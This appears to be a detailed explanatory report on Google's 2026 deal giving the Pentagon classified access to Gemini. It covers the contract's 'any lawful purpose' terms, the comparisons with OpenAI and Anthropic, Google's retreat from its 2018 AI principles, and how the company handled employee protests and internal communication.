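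These protections also have weaknesses. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes an OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, who called the guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing". After a public outcry, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to strengthen the protections against surveillance, but had not formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it on 3 March. The Intercept concluded that the wording still allows any use the government considers legal.

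OpenAI's position is harder to judge because of a dispute over whether it agreed to limit its models' refusals. One document in The Intercept's set describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the phrase came from the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The government blacked out the corresponding passage in the version for classified networks. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI accepted. Google's duty to adjust its filters could also give the Pentagon a model that seldom refuses.

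Much less is known about xAI. It agreed to lawful use without publishing any limits, and it had a classified deal by 23 February. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to Fortune. The Intercept found an entirely blacked-out section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February. It found no such section in the papers from Google or xAI, but this is weak evidence about Google's classified deal, which the government had not yet released.

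On the available evidence, Google's terms are looser than OpenAI's, as Axios also reported and Alex Turner argued when he left Google DeepMind. The clearest difference is that OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google has to help change its own filters. How much this matters depends on how often OpenAI uses its discretion against the Pentagon's wishes. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting its contract as strict.

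### What happened to the company that refused?

The Pentagon demanded these terms. In its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and told staff that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers or users intend.

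In February, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for national security work but still banned the military by contract from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These were prohibitions, unlike the "should not" in Google's contract.

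Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the dispute from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Lawfare, President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using them.

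The Pentagon had tried to compromise with Anthropic by offering terms that included some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI then agreed to lawful use with stated red lines, which suggests that the Pentagon would accept written limits as long as they did not override its own judgment of what was lawful.

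Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws, and has won one case and lost the other. In August Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court for Northern California, ruled in its favour. Vincent quotes her calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless", and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that she found they were retaliation that violated the constitutional right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

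On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

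The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that it had moved about 90% of the work and would finish by the end of the month. He argued that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

Google signed less than two months after the order to remove Claude, so its managers knew the risks of refusing. Fortune mentions the legal and business risks among the arguments Google could make. But those risks don't fully explain the terms of Google's deal, because OpenAI kept control of its filters on the day Hegseth's deadline ran out, and the Pentagon did not punish it.

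The eight companies in the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, all eight will provide their technology for "lawful operational use", which includes helping soldiers make decisions. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in. If so, Google's deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position as well as giving the Pentagon another model. Anthropic wanted stricter limits, and The Next Web reports that Google is investing up to $40 billion in the company.

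### Why did Google leave the drone contest?

Google has turned down some military work. On 11 February, it told the government it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest after advancing in it. The contest was for technology that lets commanders steer swarms of autonomous drones by voice, by turning a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions.

Google's official reason for leaving the contest was a lack of "resourcing". According to The Next Web, records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google withdrew more than ten weeks before the classified deal, although The Next Web's headline puts both on the same day. Bloomberg revealed the withdrawal on the day the deal became public.

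The episode suggests that Google distinguishes between building a weapon system and selling a general model to people who may use it in one. The distinction has some merit, because engineers who design a drone controller know what it is for. But the classified deal makes it less important, because military programmers with access to Gemini could try to build a similar controller themselves. The wording on autonomous weapons would probably not prevent this, since a commander who gives spoken orders exercises at least some human control.

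### What has become public since?

Congress has not passed limits on military AI that would make up for weak contracts. Lawfare calls the present system "regulation by contract" and argues that government purchasing rules were never designed to settle questions about those limits. In her letter of 6 July, Warren wrote that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had given lawmakers no details of the contracts beyond the permission for lawful use. She requested the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July and asked whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused to Anthropic.

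No later change to Google's terms is publicly known. In September, The Intercept published documents including a heavily redacted copy of OpenAI's contract for classified networks. It was still waiting for the government to hand over Google's contract.

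## Did Google break a promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools?

Google promised in 2018 not to use AI in weapons or in some kinds of surveillance. It withdrew that promise in February 2025, almost fifteen months before it signed the classified deal, so the deal did not break a promise still in force. Critics have a stronger case when they object that Google took back a commitment its employees had relied on. They are also partly right that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied that anything had changed.

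### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

In September 2017 Google took on a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Drones record more video than analysts can watch, so the Pentagon wanted software to pick out objects in it. Google later described its part as "low-res object identification" and said the main intention was to save lives, but software that finds vehicles in drone footage also helps officers who want to bomb them.

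After the technology site Gizmodo revealed the contract in early 2018, about 4,000 employees, including Mayrhofer, signed a letter of protest. They argued that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Fox News) and demanded a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (The Quint). The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* reports that a dozen or more employees resigned.

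Google gave way over Maven. On 7 June 2018, Diane Greene, who then ran its cloud business, wrote that the company would seek no further Maven work but would honour the existing agreement, which ran until 2019. Chief executive Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles the same day.

### What did Google promise?

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. Most of the document consists of seven general aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. After these, Google listed four areas in which it would not "design or deploy AI":

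- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it, and would add safety constraints)
- weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- technologies that collect or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
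- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The protesters had asked for much more, but Google did not promise in 2018 to stop working with the Pentagon. Directly below the list, Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He also said the company would look for more such work.

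The words "principal purpose" narrowed the ban on weapons further. Google's rule covered things like a rifle sight, whose main purpose is to help someone shoot, but not things like a map, which artillery officers use but which has many other uses.

At the time, however, Google described the rule more strictly than it had written it. Greene announced that the company "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems", and a company can support such use without designing or deploying anything itself. A Google representative told The Verge that the company would probably have stayed out of Project Maven if the principles had existed earlier. The representative called the drone work non-offensive, which the new rules arguably allowed, but said it was too close for comfort. Employees who read these statements had good reason to expect Google to avoid even work that came close to what the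 rules prohibited.

### What changed in February 2025?

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new principles replaced the seven aims and the list of excluded uses with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The words "weapon" and "surveillance" do not appear in Google's revised *AI Principles*.

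As under its old rules, Google still commits to respecting widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and it still compares benefits with risks. But the 2018 rules prohibited weapons and abusive surveillance regardless of the benefits, whereas since 2025 Google has weighed each project individually and could in principle approve a weapon.

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology almost as common as mobile phones. Governments and international bodies had published their own standards, which companies could now follow. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI, and Hassabis and Manyika thought democracies should lead and should work with companies on AI that "supports national security". Hassabis made a similar case that month in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025),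 saying that large language models had become a commodity, with Chinese, Western and open-source versions widely available, and that "Western democratic values are under threat".

These are reasons for working with governments, which the old rules already allowed, but they do not explain why Google needed to drop the ban on weapons. The examples Hassabis gave Axios were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI. Pichai had named cybersecurity as permitted work in 2018, and nothing on his list ruled out protecting people from disease. The point about commodities supports either choice. If anyone can get a good model, Google does little harm by selling one to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon loses little if Google declines.

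A stronger argument is that a democracy under attack needs weapons as well as secure computers, and that a company that wants it to survive has reason to help with both. This would have justified removing the ban, or at least adding an exception for defence. Hassabis did not make this argument to Axios, and he repeated that he opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision.

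### Would the 2018 rules have excluded the classified deal?

The ban on weapons matters most in judging whether Google broke its promise. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and its principal purpose is plainly not to injure people. If the ban concerned the model's purpose, the classified deal would clearly comply.

But Google had promised not to deploy AI *in* weapons or in other technologies built to cause or facilitate injury. On this reading, the rule depends on the purpose of the system that contains the model. A program that ranks buildings for air strikes exists to help an air force attack them, even if the model inside it has other uses. Putting Gemini into such a program would break the 2018 rule, and a contract that allows any lawful purpose leaves the Pentagon free to do so.

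Google could answer that it only supplied a general tool and that the Pentagon would deploy the model. The 2018 documents partly support this. Greene admitted that Google could not control every later use of its technology, and the principles distinguished between providing general-purpose tools and developing custom solutions.

But Google had also promised that, for technologies with many uses, it would consider their likely use, how easily they could be adapted to a harmful one, whether they were unique, how large an effect they would have and how closely Google was involved. Gemini isn't unique, since the Pentagon can get comparable models from OpenAI and xAI, and this favours the deal. The other considerations count against it or are mixed. Gemini is easy to build into targeting software, and the effect could be large because the Pentagon is one of the largest armed organisations in the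 world. Google also does more than sell the model, because it reportedly has to help adjust the safety filters when the government asks.

Google probably could not tell in any particular case whether the Pentagon was using Gemini in a weapon, since it reportedly cannot see what happens on the classified networks. Under the 2018 rules it did not need to know, because it had to judge the likely use before going ahead. The reported contract mentions autonomous weapons and target selection, so both sides had thought of these uses.

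Google's conduct soon after it published the principles supports the same conclusion. According to The Verge, the Maven contract was partly a trial for a much larger Pentagon contract, estimated to be worth $10 billion. Google dropped out of the competition for the larger contract in October 2018, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required government certifications. Yet in 2026 it signed a contract under which it would remain uncertain about the work.

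Google's 2018 ban on surveillance would have been less of an obstacle, because it covered only surveillance that violated international norms. The classified deal discourages only domestic mass surveillance, so it allows some spying abroad that the old rule might have excluded. How much is hard to tell, because the norms were vague and disputed from the start, and a promise to follow them ruled out only extreme cases. In 2018, Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* quoted Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had organised an academic letter against Project Maven, as calling the international norms on espionage and mass surveillance "contested and debated".

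The exclusion concerning international law was even narrower, because it covered only technologies with an unlawful *purpose*. Gemini has no such purpose, and neither does a contract for lawful uses, unless the US government's interpretation of what is lawful conflicts with international law.

The remaining promise, on overall harm, had always left room for Google's judgment, and its managers could have concluded that the benefits to national security outweighed the risks. They would have found it harder to meet the condition that risky projects include "appropriate safety constraints", because Google reportedly has to help change those constraints on request. They would also have had to weigh harms they could not observe.

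A lawyer could therefore have argued that the classified deal complied with the wording of Google's 2018 rules because Google sold only a general tool. But the deal conflicts with how Google publicly explained those rules at the time, when it considered even analyzing drone footage too close to what they prohibited. The deal permits that analysis, and it also permits selecting targets as long as there is some human oversight.

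### Was Google free to withdraw its rules?

By April 2026 only Google's revised principles applied, and the evidence does not show that Google broke them. They are so general that a breach would be hard to prove. The nearest thing to a breach concerns monitoring. The principles include "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" in responsible deployment, but Google reportedly cannot monitor how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Google could reply that the military does the monitoring, or that the principles describe its general approach and not a duty in every contract.

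Withdrawing the old rules is a separate issue. The AI Principles had features of both a policy and a promise. A company can normally change a policy whenever it likes, but only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it.

Pichai left room for change when he announced the principles, expressing "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". By 2024 Google had also added a sentence under the exclusions in its *AI Principles*: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Employees who read that could tell the exclusions might change.

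On the other hand, Pichai used the language of commitment ("we will not") and published the list to settle a dispute. Employees had protested and some had resigned, and the new rules gave the others a reason to stay and recruits a reason to join. A warning that the list might "evolve" also suggests adding or refining an item as experience grows, but Google deleted the whole list.

Google made the change publicly but was not frank about it. Hassabis and Manyika described the new headings at length without mentioning that the exclusions had gone. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). Gizmodo found a note at the top of Pichai's old post saying that Google had "made updates" to the principles, but readers had to compare the two versions to see what had changed. Journalists did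 so within a day. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, accused Google of breaking its promise.

The long gap before the classified deal weakens this complaint, because anyone who had relied on the exclusions could have objected or left in February 2025. Mayrhofer did neither then. But a researcher who helped build Gemini in 2023 did so under a published rule against putting Google's AI into weapons. Google owned that work, so the researcher could not take it back when the company removed the rule. Google was legally free to change its policy, but employees who did such work have a fair moral complaint.

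Google's main defence is that it still examines difficult contracts. Hassabis told Axios that the company had "the right committees" and the right senior people to weigh such trade-offs. Google left the Pentagon's drone contest after an ethics review, which is some evidence for this. No account of a similar review of the classified deal has become public. Even a careful review is a poor substitute for a rule, because employees cannot tell in advance what it will allow and outsiders cannot check whether Google has followed it.

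### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis went further in an April 2025 interview with TIME, a year before Google signed the deal. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build very advanced AI, and Hassabis said he did not think he had. Google had "updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, he said, but "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental point had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

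He was right about the two parts he named, which were in the 2018 principles and are in the current version. But he left out the bans on weapons and surveillance, which he had helped remove less than three months earlier. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner compares the interview with the announcement and concludes that both statements "cannot be true".

On a kinder reading, Hassabis may have meant that Google's underlying values had not changed. He had just acknowledged the update, so he was not trying to hide it, and he had earlier told Axios that "our values and our intent" were the same. That claim is at least possible, but Google still gave up a fixed rule and replaced it with a judgment about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

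Taken literally, the remark to TIME was false, and it played down a change that mattered to many of his employees. It is weak evidence that he meant to deceive, because the old and new texts were both public and he mentioned the update in the same answer. Google has continued to describe the principles in grand terms. In February 2026, PC Gamer quoted a company report that called them "north star standards".

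### What had DeepMind promised?

DeepMind's own commitments were older, and one was much stricter. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, its founders obtained a condition that none of its technology would be used for "military or intelligence purposes", in Hassabis's words as quoted by Turner. Unlike the AI Principles, this condition made no exception for cybersecurity or healthcare and did not depend on a technology's principal purpose. The classified deal would violate it, since classified networks are for military and intelligence work.

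The condition had lost all effect well before the deal. Perrigo writes that the pledge "is no more" and that Google sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the US and Israeli militaries. TIME had reported the Israeli sales in 2024, while the AI Principles still contained their exclusions. In 2023, Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. The merged lab built Gemini, so Google could argue that the model was not purely DeepMind's technology.

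Whether Google broke its word depends on how the condition ended, which is unclear. The condition was part of a private agreement between Google and the people who sold DeepMind. If the founders agreed to drop it, Google did not break its word to them. Hassabis, at least, defended the change to TIME and did not accuse Google of a breach. Researchers who had joined DeepMind because of the condition had no say in whether it was dropped.

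The other commitment was a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which DeepMind signed in July 2018. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Hassabis and his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed, as did Jeff Dean, a leading Google researcher who has since left the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised the pledge. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals among the first signatories. She names DeepMind, but not Google as a whole.

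The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Conn explains that the pledge covered weapons that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It did not cover drones under human control or systems that only shoot down other weapons. The pledge therefore does not cover most of the military work that the classified deal permits, including target selection with a human decision before each strike.

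The deal may permit some weapons that Hassabis and Legg promised not to support. Their pledge requires a person to approve each strike, while the contract's vague standard of "appropriate" human oversight may not.

Turner thinks the deal appears to violate the pledge, because Google gave up its ability to restrict what the Pentagon does. He thinks an honest signatory would explain how staying at Google fits the pledge, explain why the pledge no longer holds, or quit. His argument depends on reading "support" broadly. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in a weapon that kills without a human decision. Supplying a general model that might later be used in such a weapon raises the same problem of indirect support as Mayrhofer's work on phones, although the leaders of the laboratory that builds Gemini are far closer to the military's use of it than he was.

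The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) called for international laws against these weapons. Because there were no such laws yet, its signatories promised to hold themselves to "a high standard". They made the pledge because the law allowed too much, so a signatory cannot keep it merely by limiting the Pentagon to "any lawful purpose".

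## Was the decision kept from employees?

Employees who followed the news knew that Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. But Google is not known to have asked its staff whether it should sign, or to have told them plainly afterwards that it had signed. Mayrhofer complained in his farewell note that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company" and, as Business Insider quotes him, that decisions were "just being decided by top-level management". He added that he had heard nothing through internal channels, even though he had been in the management chain.

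This complaint combines three claims: that staff did not know about the deal beforehand, that Google did not consult them, and that it did not inform them afterwards. Mayrhofer's experience is weak evidence for any of them, because managers could have briefed hundreds of people in the cloud business and at DeepMind without a part-time adviser on Android hearing of it.

### What could employees know before the signing?

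Google's leaders had told some staff where the company was heading. At a meeting of DeepMind employees in January 2026, Tom Lue, the laboratory's vice president for global affairs, said Google was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot's summary of a Business Insider article. Claw Times, summarising the same article, attributes the phrase to Hassabis. Lue also said Google had a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against its AI Principles, and mentioned talks with governments about cybersecurity and biosecurity. Published accounts of the meeting do not mention putting Gemini on classified networks.

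Employees learned about the negotiations from journalists. By 26 February the press was reporting that Google was "close" to a deal on classified work. In March the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Bloomberg that talks about using Gemini on classified systems were under way. In April The Information reported that the two sides were moving towards "all lawful uses", according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

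Many employees objected well before the signing. About 800 joined OpenAI staff in a February letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, The Next Web reports, and over 100 at DeepMind signed an internal letter against using the lab's research or models for weapons. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies backed Anthropic in court in March. One of them was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

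These employees clearly knew about the talks, but they were a small part of a workforce of well over 150,000. In May, a DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity said that many colleagues were still unaware of the deal and that some had not even heard of the protest against it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). This is one person's impression, but it is believable because staff who did not follow the news had few other ways to find out.

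### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who later resigned over the deal, gives the most detailed account of an attempt to influence the decision. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, he describes two months of petitions, memos and messages to executives. His account may be biased because he lost the argument, but other reporting confirms several of the main events.

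On 26 February Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel, warning colleagues about what the Pentagon might consider lawful and urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. He then wrote to them privately, because he understood that Google discouraged organising directly in large internal channels. Within a day or two he and a few friends had collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* also reports the petition, quoting its plea that Dean "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed the signatories' red lines.

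Turner wanted to offer management an alternative as well as an objection. In his own time, he wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. The proposal would have ruled out targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

The proposal also included a review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts. Google's cloud division would have had two of the seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Turner was asking for much less than a staff veto, because managers could still have overruled the body. They would have had to disclose doing so in a yearly report to all employees working on AI.

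On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean, who did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. After a reminder, one of them referred him to members of the policy team, who seemed enthusiastic but told him that an answer would take months. Turner asked the senior employees to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He received no reply. Google signed the deal less than four weeks after his message to Hassabis.

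Turner is the only source for what happened to his proposal. He concedes that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about, and the policy staff may have assessed his ideas without telling him. He also thinks the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and he wanted Google to walk away if it did. Even so, if his dates are right, Google could not have consulted him properly at the pace its policy team proposed, because an answer after several months is of little use when the Pentagon has given its suppliers until early July to accept its terms.

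Turner makes a more serious allegation, that throughout March senior managers assured him leadership shared his concerns and would not sign a deal for all lawful uses. He disagreed and circulated a memo explaining why he expected Google to give in. He does not name the managers, who may have been honestly predicting the outcome of talks they had no part in.

Liguori's experience partly supports Turner's account. According to The Next Web, she told Bloomberg that the main response to workers' concerns was to encourage them to trust leadership to sign good contracts, which is vaguer than a promise not to sign. If managers did give the assurance Turner describes, it was worse than saying nothing, because employees who believed it had no reason to protest while there was still time.

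### The letter of 27 April

The largest protest came on the day Google signed the deal. In an open letter, hundreds of employees urged Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could not see or stop harmful uses on classified networks. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their concern about "ongoing negotiations", so they knew about the talks but evidently did not know that Google would sign within hours.

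According to Quartz (2026), they also asked Google to disclose its current contracts with the Department of Defense and to set up a permanent ethics board, with employees among its members, to evaluate any military deal.

Reports published around the day of the letter put the number of signatures at more than 560, more than 580 or more than 600. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) gives the last figure and lists DeepMind and the cloud business among the signatories' divisions. By 4 May the total had risen to around a thousand, according to the anonymous researcher who spoke to Nolan. About a third of the early signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

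More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. This helps Mayrhofer's case more than his own rank does, because if people that senior had to petition the chief executive, seniority alone evidently did not give them much influence over the deal. Google may still have consulted some senior staff. Turner knew of one senior person who was working hard to stop the deal from inside, and the company's lawyers and cloud managers must have helped prepare it.

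Mayrhofer's charge largely holds on consultation. The letter cannot count as consultation, since the contract must have been almost ready when the letter arrived. Google's leaders had heard objections since February, and a company can listen to employees without agreeing with them. But no public evidence shows that management invited objections to this deal or explained to the petitioners why it had rejected their objections.

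### What did Kent Walker tell staff?

Turner learned of the signing at 11.45 at night from a group on Signal, a messaging app Google does not run. He writes that the company never announced the deal internally.

On 28 April Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, sent staff a memo. Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, he wrote, and still thought it important to support national security "in a thoughtful and responsible way". According to the Financial Times, he gave several reasons:

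- Google had already done classified work for government agencies, for example on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare.
- Working with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology.
- Governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems, including for national security.
- Google's approach was in line with that of other major AI laboratories.

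Walker also repeated Google's public position on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Walker apparently did not mention that Google had just signed a contract. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, and Miller (2026) also reports in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that Walker did not directly confirm it. According to the Financial Times headline, Google told staff it was proud of the contract, but the words quoted from Walker are about defence work in general.

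His examples were also much milder than what the contract allows. An employee who knew only the memo might have pictured Gemini translating for diplomats, but the reported terms also let officers use it to choose targets. None of the published extracts mentions that Google had no veto or that it had to help change its safety filters. Walker's point about open-source models shows that the Pentagon had alternatives, but employees wanted to know what Google had agreed to do with the model they had built.

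Google's press office was more direct with journalists, confirming the signing to them in late April. The Pentagon announced the deal on 1 May, before Mayrhofer wrote his note.

"None of this" is an exaggeration, because management did tell employees something about military work in Walker's memo. But the memo defended such work in general and did not mention the new contract. Unless Google sent a clearer message that has not been made public, Mayrhofer is right that it did not properly inform its staff.

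### Closed forums and lifetime clauses

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company cracked down on internal communication after employees protested the project. She said it closed many internal mailing lists and the company's social network, which made it harder to organise. This is one former employee's account, and Google may have had other reasons for closing the forums, but it is consistent with the complaints of people who stayed longer.

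IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* reports that staff have said they are not allowed to discuss US immigration enforcement, or whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, on internal forums. Liguori told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that after returning from maternity leave in August 2025 she asked to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel in a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about the contract in internal channels. She said that those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language".

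Google seems to have been more tolerant of arguments about the Pentagon. Turner's posts attracted wide support, and on his last day he used the same channel to challenge Hassabis's claim that the AI Principles had not changed. He does not report that anyone deleted his messages. So employees did debate the deal, at least within DeepMind. Mayrhofer's statement is wrong if he meant that nobody in the company discussed it, but more accurate if he meant that management did not take part in any debate.

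Criticising Google in public carried a greater risk. Some DeepMind employees in Britain had signed contracts with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them indefinitely from speaking badly of the company. Liguori told the BBC that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which reproduces much of the BBC's report. She also said people at Google felt watched and feared for their careers.

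After two researchers resigned in October, British colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee said that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people".

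British law voids a confidentiality clause where it would prevent a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest, such as those about a crime or a danger to health and safety. But a researcher who considers a lawful contract immoral may have nothing of that kind to disclose, and would then have little protection.

Google relaxed the clause in November. It first said that the restriction would not apply to new employees after they left, but that existing contracts would stay the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Breese reported a day later that an executive had told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. This promise leaves the clause in place and does not protect people who still work there.

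The clause was still in place when Google signed the deal, but some employees still criticized the deal publicly. Turner called the terms "shameful" on X while he was still an employee. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed", and stayed until October. It is unknown whether Mayrhofer's contract contained such a clause. A ban on public criticism can't explain why Google told its staff so little, though it may have discouraged some employees from telling outsiders what they knew.

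### Do classification and negotiation justify the silence?

Responding to the BBC's questions about staff concerns in October, a Google spokesperson said the company followed "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which included checking them against its AI Principles. According to Slashdot, employees also had "dedicated channels" for raising concerns safely, and Google had strict policies against retaliation.

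Both statements may be true without addressing Mayrhofer's objection. A review can be thorough even if only a few lawyers and executives take part. Channels for reporting misconduct let employees raise concerns with management, but they do not oblige anyone to explain a decision. Turner's messages reached the head of DeepMind, but Turner still did not find out from Google that it had signed. The signatories' fear of retaliation does not prove that Google punished anyone, although it suggests that many of them did not trust the policies.

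Google could reasonably keep some things secret. Classification covers what the military does with Gemini, and people without a clearance have no right to learn about military missions or targets. A supplier also has good reason to hide the weakest terms it would accept during negotiations. Google had reason to expect leaks, because a recording of the January staff meeting had reached Business Insider by March. It had also seen what happened to Anthropic after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public.

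Google could still have consulted staff about principles. It could have asked DeepMind's researchers which military uses they considered too dangerous for a model with Gemini's known weaknesses, without revealing what it was offering the Pentagon. Hegseth's January memo had already made the Pentagon's central demand public.

Ongoing negotiations also stopped being a reason for secrecy once the deal was signed. The deal's existence was not classified, and OpenAI had published part of its own contract with the Pentagon. Google may have had a duty to the Pentagon to keep specific terms confidential, but on 28 April it could at least have told its employees what it was telling reporters: that it had signed a deal covering classified work.

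## Does "any lawful purpose" keep the military within international law?

The phrase offers more protection against unlawful methods of fighting than against unlawful wars. The US military's rules require it to follow the laws of war. But a president's lawyers decide whether he may use force at all, and they have long held that US law lets him override the UN Charter. In his farewell note, Mayrhofer accused the current government of repeatedly violating international law, citing the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific since September 2025, the attack on Venezuela in January 2026, and the war on Iran that began in February.

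### Who decides what is lawful?

The known wording of Google's contract does not specify which law "lawful" refers to. A contract between an American company and a US department would normally fall under US law, and senior Pentagon officials seem to read the phrase that way. According to Quartz, they argue that the military should be free to use commercial AI wherever this is legal, and that it would still have to follow US law and military rules.

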